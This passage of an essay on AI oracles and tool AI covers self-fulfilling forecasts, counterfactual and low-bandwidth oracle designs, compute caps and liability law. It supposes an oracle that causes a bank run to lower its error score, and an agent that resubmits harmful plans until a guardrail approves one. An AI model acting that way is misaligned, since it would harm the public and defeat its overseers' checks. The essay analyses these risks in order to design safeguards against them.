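Even an honest forecast can change events once people read it. Suppose a finance ministry asks an oracle AI how likely a large bank is to fail this month, and publishes the answer. A forecast of 2% would be accurate, because depositors would stay calm and the bank would have a 2% chance of failing. But a forecast of 99.9% would also be accurate, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money and raise the chance of failure to 99.9%.

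An oracle rewarded for accuracy could have a reason to cause the bank run. A common measure of a forecast's error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. An accurate forecast p has an expected error of p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 for the 2% forecast and 0.001 for the 99.9% forecast. The oracle would therefore cut its expected error by about 95% if it ruined the bank.

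Sometimes no forecast stays accurate after publication. Suppose the chance of a shortage of hospital beds is 80% if the health ministry does nothing and 5% if it buys more beds. The ministry always buys more when the published forecast is above 50%. If the oracle forecasts 80%, the ministry buys beds and the true chance is 5%. If the oracle forecasts 5%, the ministry does nothing and the true chance is 80%.

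The oracle can avoid this by giving both conditional forecasts and letting the ministry choose. That works when one institution makes the decision, but it doesn't help with a bank run, because thousands of depositors react to the announcement itself.

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and the scaffold looks for one that would still be accurate once people had read it. If there are several, it chooses by a written rule, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. Under that rule, it would announce that the bank had a 2% chance of failing. But the people who wrote the rule would have helped to decide whether the bank survived, and depositors who knew about the rule might stop believing reassuring forecasts.

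### Oracles that cannot gain from manipulation

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for an oracle that may have dangerous goals. One of them, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody would read the answer. The system occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, and developers score the oracle only on those answers. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out, the oracle then has no incentive to influence the real world, because events there do not affect its score. It could not improve its score by forecasting a bank run and thereby causing one, since depositors would have to read the forecast first.

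A counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which makes it suitable for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because people act on them. If the oracle predicts that 5,000 people will die in an outbreak, a health ministry can read the warning and try to prevent the deaths.

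If people acted successfully on the oracle's warnings, though, its forecasts would look wrong. If it forecasts 5,000 deaths and the ministry acts and only 500 people die, the public record will show a forecast that was ten times too high. Shulman expected a good public record to persuade people to follow AI advice, but this oracle's record would be a fair measure of its accuracy only for the answers that nobody saw.

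If the system erased one answer in 100 and the ministry asked 100 questions a year, developers would get about one score a year, and officials would have to make the matching decision without the system's help. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so the ministry would see every answer.

A counterfactual oracle also cannot tell officials how well its own recommendation would work, because it assumes that nobody will read the recommendation.

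The other design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, can send only a small amount of information. The ministry might list eight vaccination schedules it would be willing to use and let the oracle pick one. A choice among eight carries three bits, too few for a manipulative argument or hidden code, whereas a 200-page report could carry hundreds of thousands. But the oracle can never suggest a ninth schedule or explain its choice, so officials cannot check its reasoning.

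A short answer from a fixed list would fit easily into the ministry's existing work, which should make the ministry more likely to act on it. It is also the easiest kind of answer to act on automatically, because a few lines of scaffold code could put the chosen schedule into effect. Both designs restrain the oracle but don't stop its owner from adding that code.

### Legal limits that favour tool AI

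The law could restrain the owners. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the AI-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to build tool AI that does not combine all three.

Aguirre proposes that governments limit the computing power that goes into any one system, with a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules. The proposal depends on tools being useful enough for people to accept them in place of general agents. If institutions neglected the tools' advice, the pressure to lift the restrictions would grow.

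A cap on computing power is easier to enforce than a limit on autonomy. Large computing centres are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can find them. A single programmer may add autonomy by writing a scaffold in an afternoon, or it may come from a change to a default setting. But a cap restricts powerful oracles as much as powerful agents, and it weakens as training methods improve. If the computing needed to train a given system fell by three quarters each year, a system that needs ten times the cap today would fit under it in less than two years, unless lawmakers kept lowering the cap.

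Strict liability reduces the incentive to let AI act, because owners must weigh the cost of rare disasters against the gains in speed. It also gives them a reason to disguise agents as tools. A hospital could have a doctor approve 200 recommendations an hour and claim that the system only gives advice. Courts would have to ask, as in the SCHUFA case, how heavily the doctor relied on the system.

Europe's experience suggests that legal limits can last. Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted automated decisions since 2018, and courts have applied it to companies that said a human was involved. But its exceptions are broad, and companies have to obey it if they want European customers. Rival countries would all have to keep to a limit on general agents, and some of them, like the UAE, want to be the first to use these agents.

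*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concludes that only global coordination can end such a race. It also suggests that countries may agree more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits from safer systems. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio has called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls.

Arms control is only partly encouraging as a model. Inspectors can track uranium and perhaps advanced chips, but they would find it much harder to tell whether those chips were running an oracle or an agent. Governments will also want exceptions. Even *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one, and any government could use that argument to justify building its own. Law therefore seems more likely to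 keep AI advisory in particular fields, such as medicine and lending, than to prevent general agents everywhere.

### Getting more from advice without delegating

Restrictions on agents would be easier to sustain if people made better use of advice. One way to help them is to ask an oracle for answers that are easier to check than to find. A timetable for 300 ambulances may take days to work out, but a dispatcher can quickly confirm that no vehicle is assigned to two places at once. Scientist AI would also let users question each step of an explanation.

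The child-welfare staff were less likely to follow risk scores that were faulty, which is evidence that people can catch mistakes when they have other information to compare with the advice. The main objection is that many important answers can't be checked this way. Officials cannot verify a forecast of deaths before they act on it, and a clear explanation may only make a wrong forecast more convincing.

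An oracle could also present its advice as a change to something the ministry already does. American cities were far more likely to adopt a nudge if it altered a message they already sent. So the oracle might suggest new wording for hospitals' existing reminders rather than a new text-message service. But this approach favours small improvements. If the best measure is a new programme, the ministry still has to find the money and staff for it, however well the oracle presents the idea.

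Officials could check advice better by reviewing a few whole plans instead of hundreds of single steps. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions, though many of the rejected plans probably just needed changes. The main objection is that a plan can leave out the harm it would do, as did the plan that moved nurses away from measles vaccination. A second AI could list everyone who would lose staff, money or care under the plan, so that officials would not depend on what the first AI included. The ministry's staff would also have to carry out the plan themselves, because if software did it, the review would only set limits on what an agent could do.

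An oracle could vet an agent's actions where decisions must be made too fast for people, as in cyber-defence. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, which suggests that software can do this job better than people, though the check was not an honest predictor of the kind LawZero wants to build. But this arrangement still lets AI act, so it makes delegation safer instead of avoiding it.

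An agent may also keep submitting harmful plans until the guardrail approves one. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans, and the misses are independent, an agent that submits 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. A limit of three attempts would reduce that chance to 3%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which could make it expensive to run.

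None of these measures does much about a minister who understands the advice and does not want to follow it. A government could put pressure on ministers, as the GAO does on federal agencies, by making them explain publicly why they rejected an oracle's advice. But ministers might then accept all the advice to avoid explaining themselves, so the government should also make them give reasons for accepting it.
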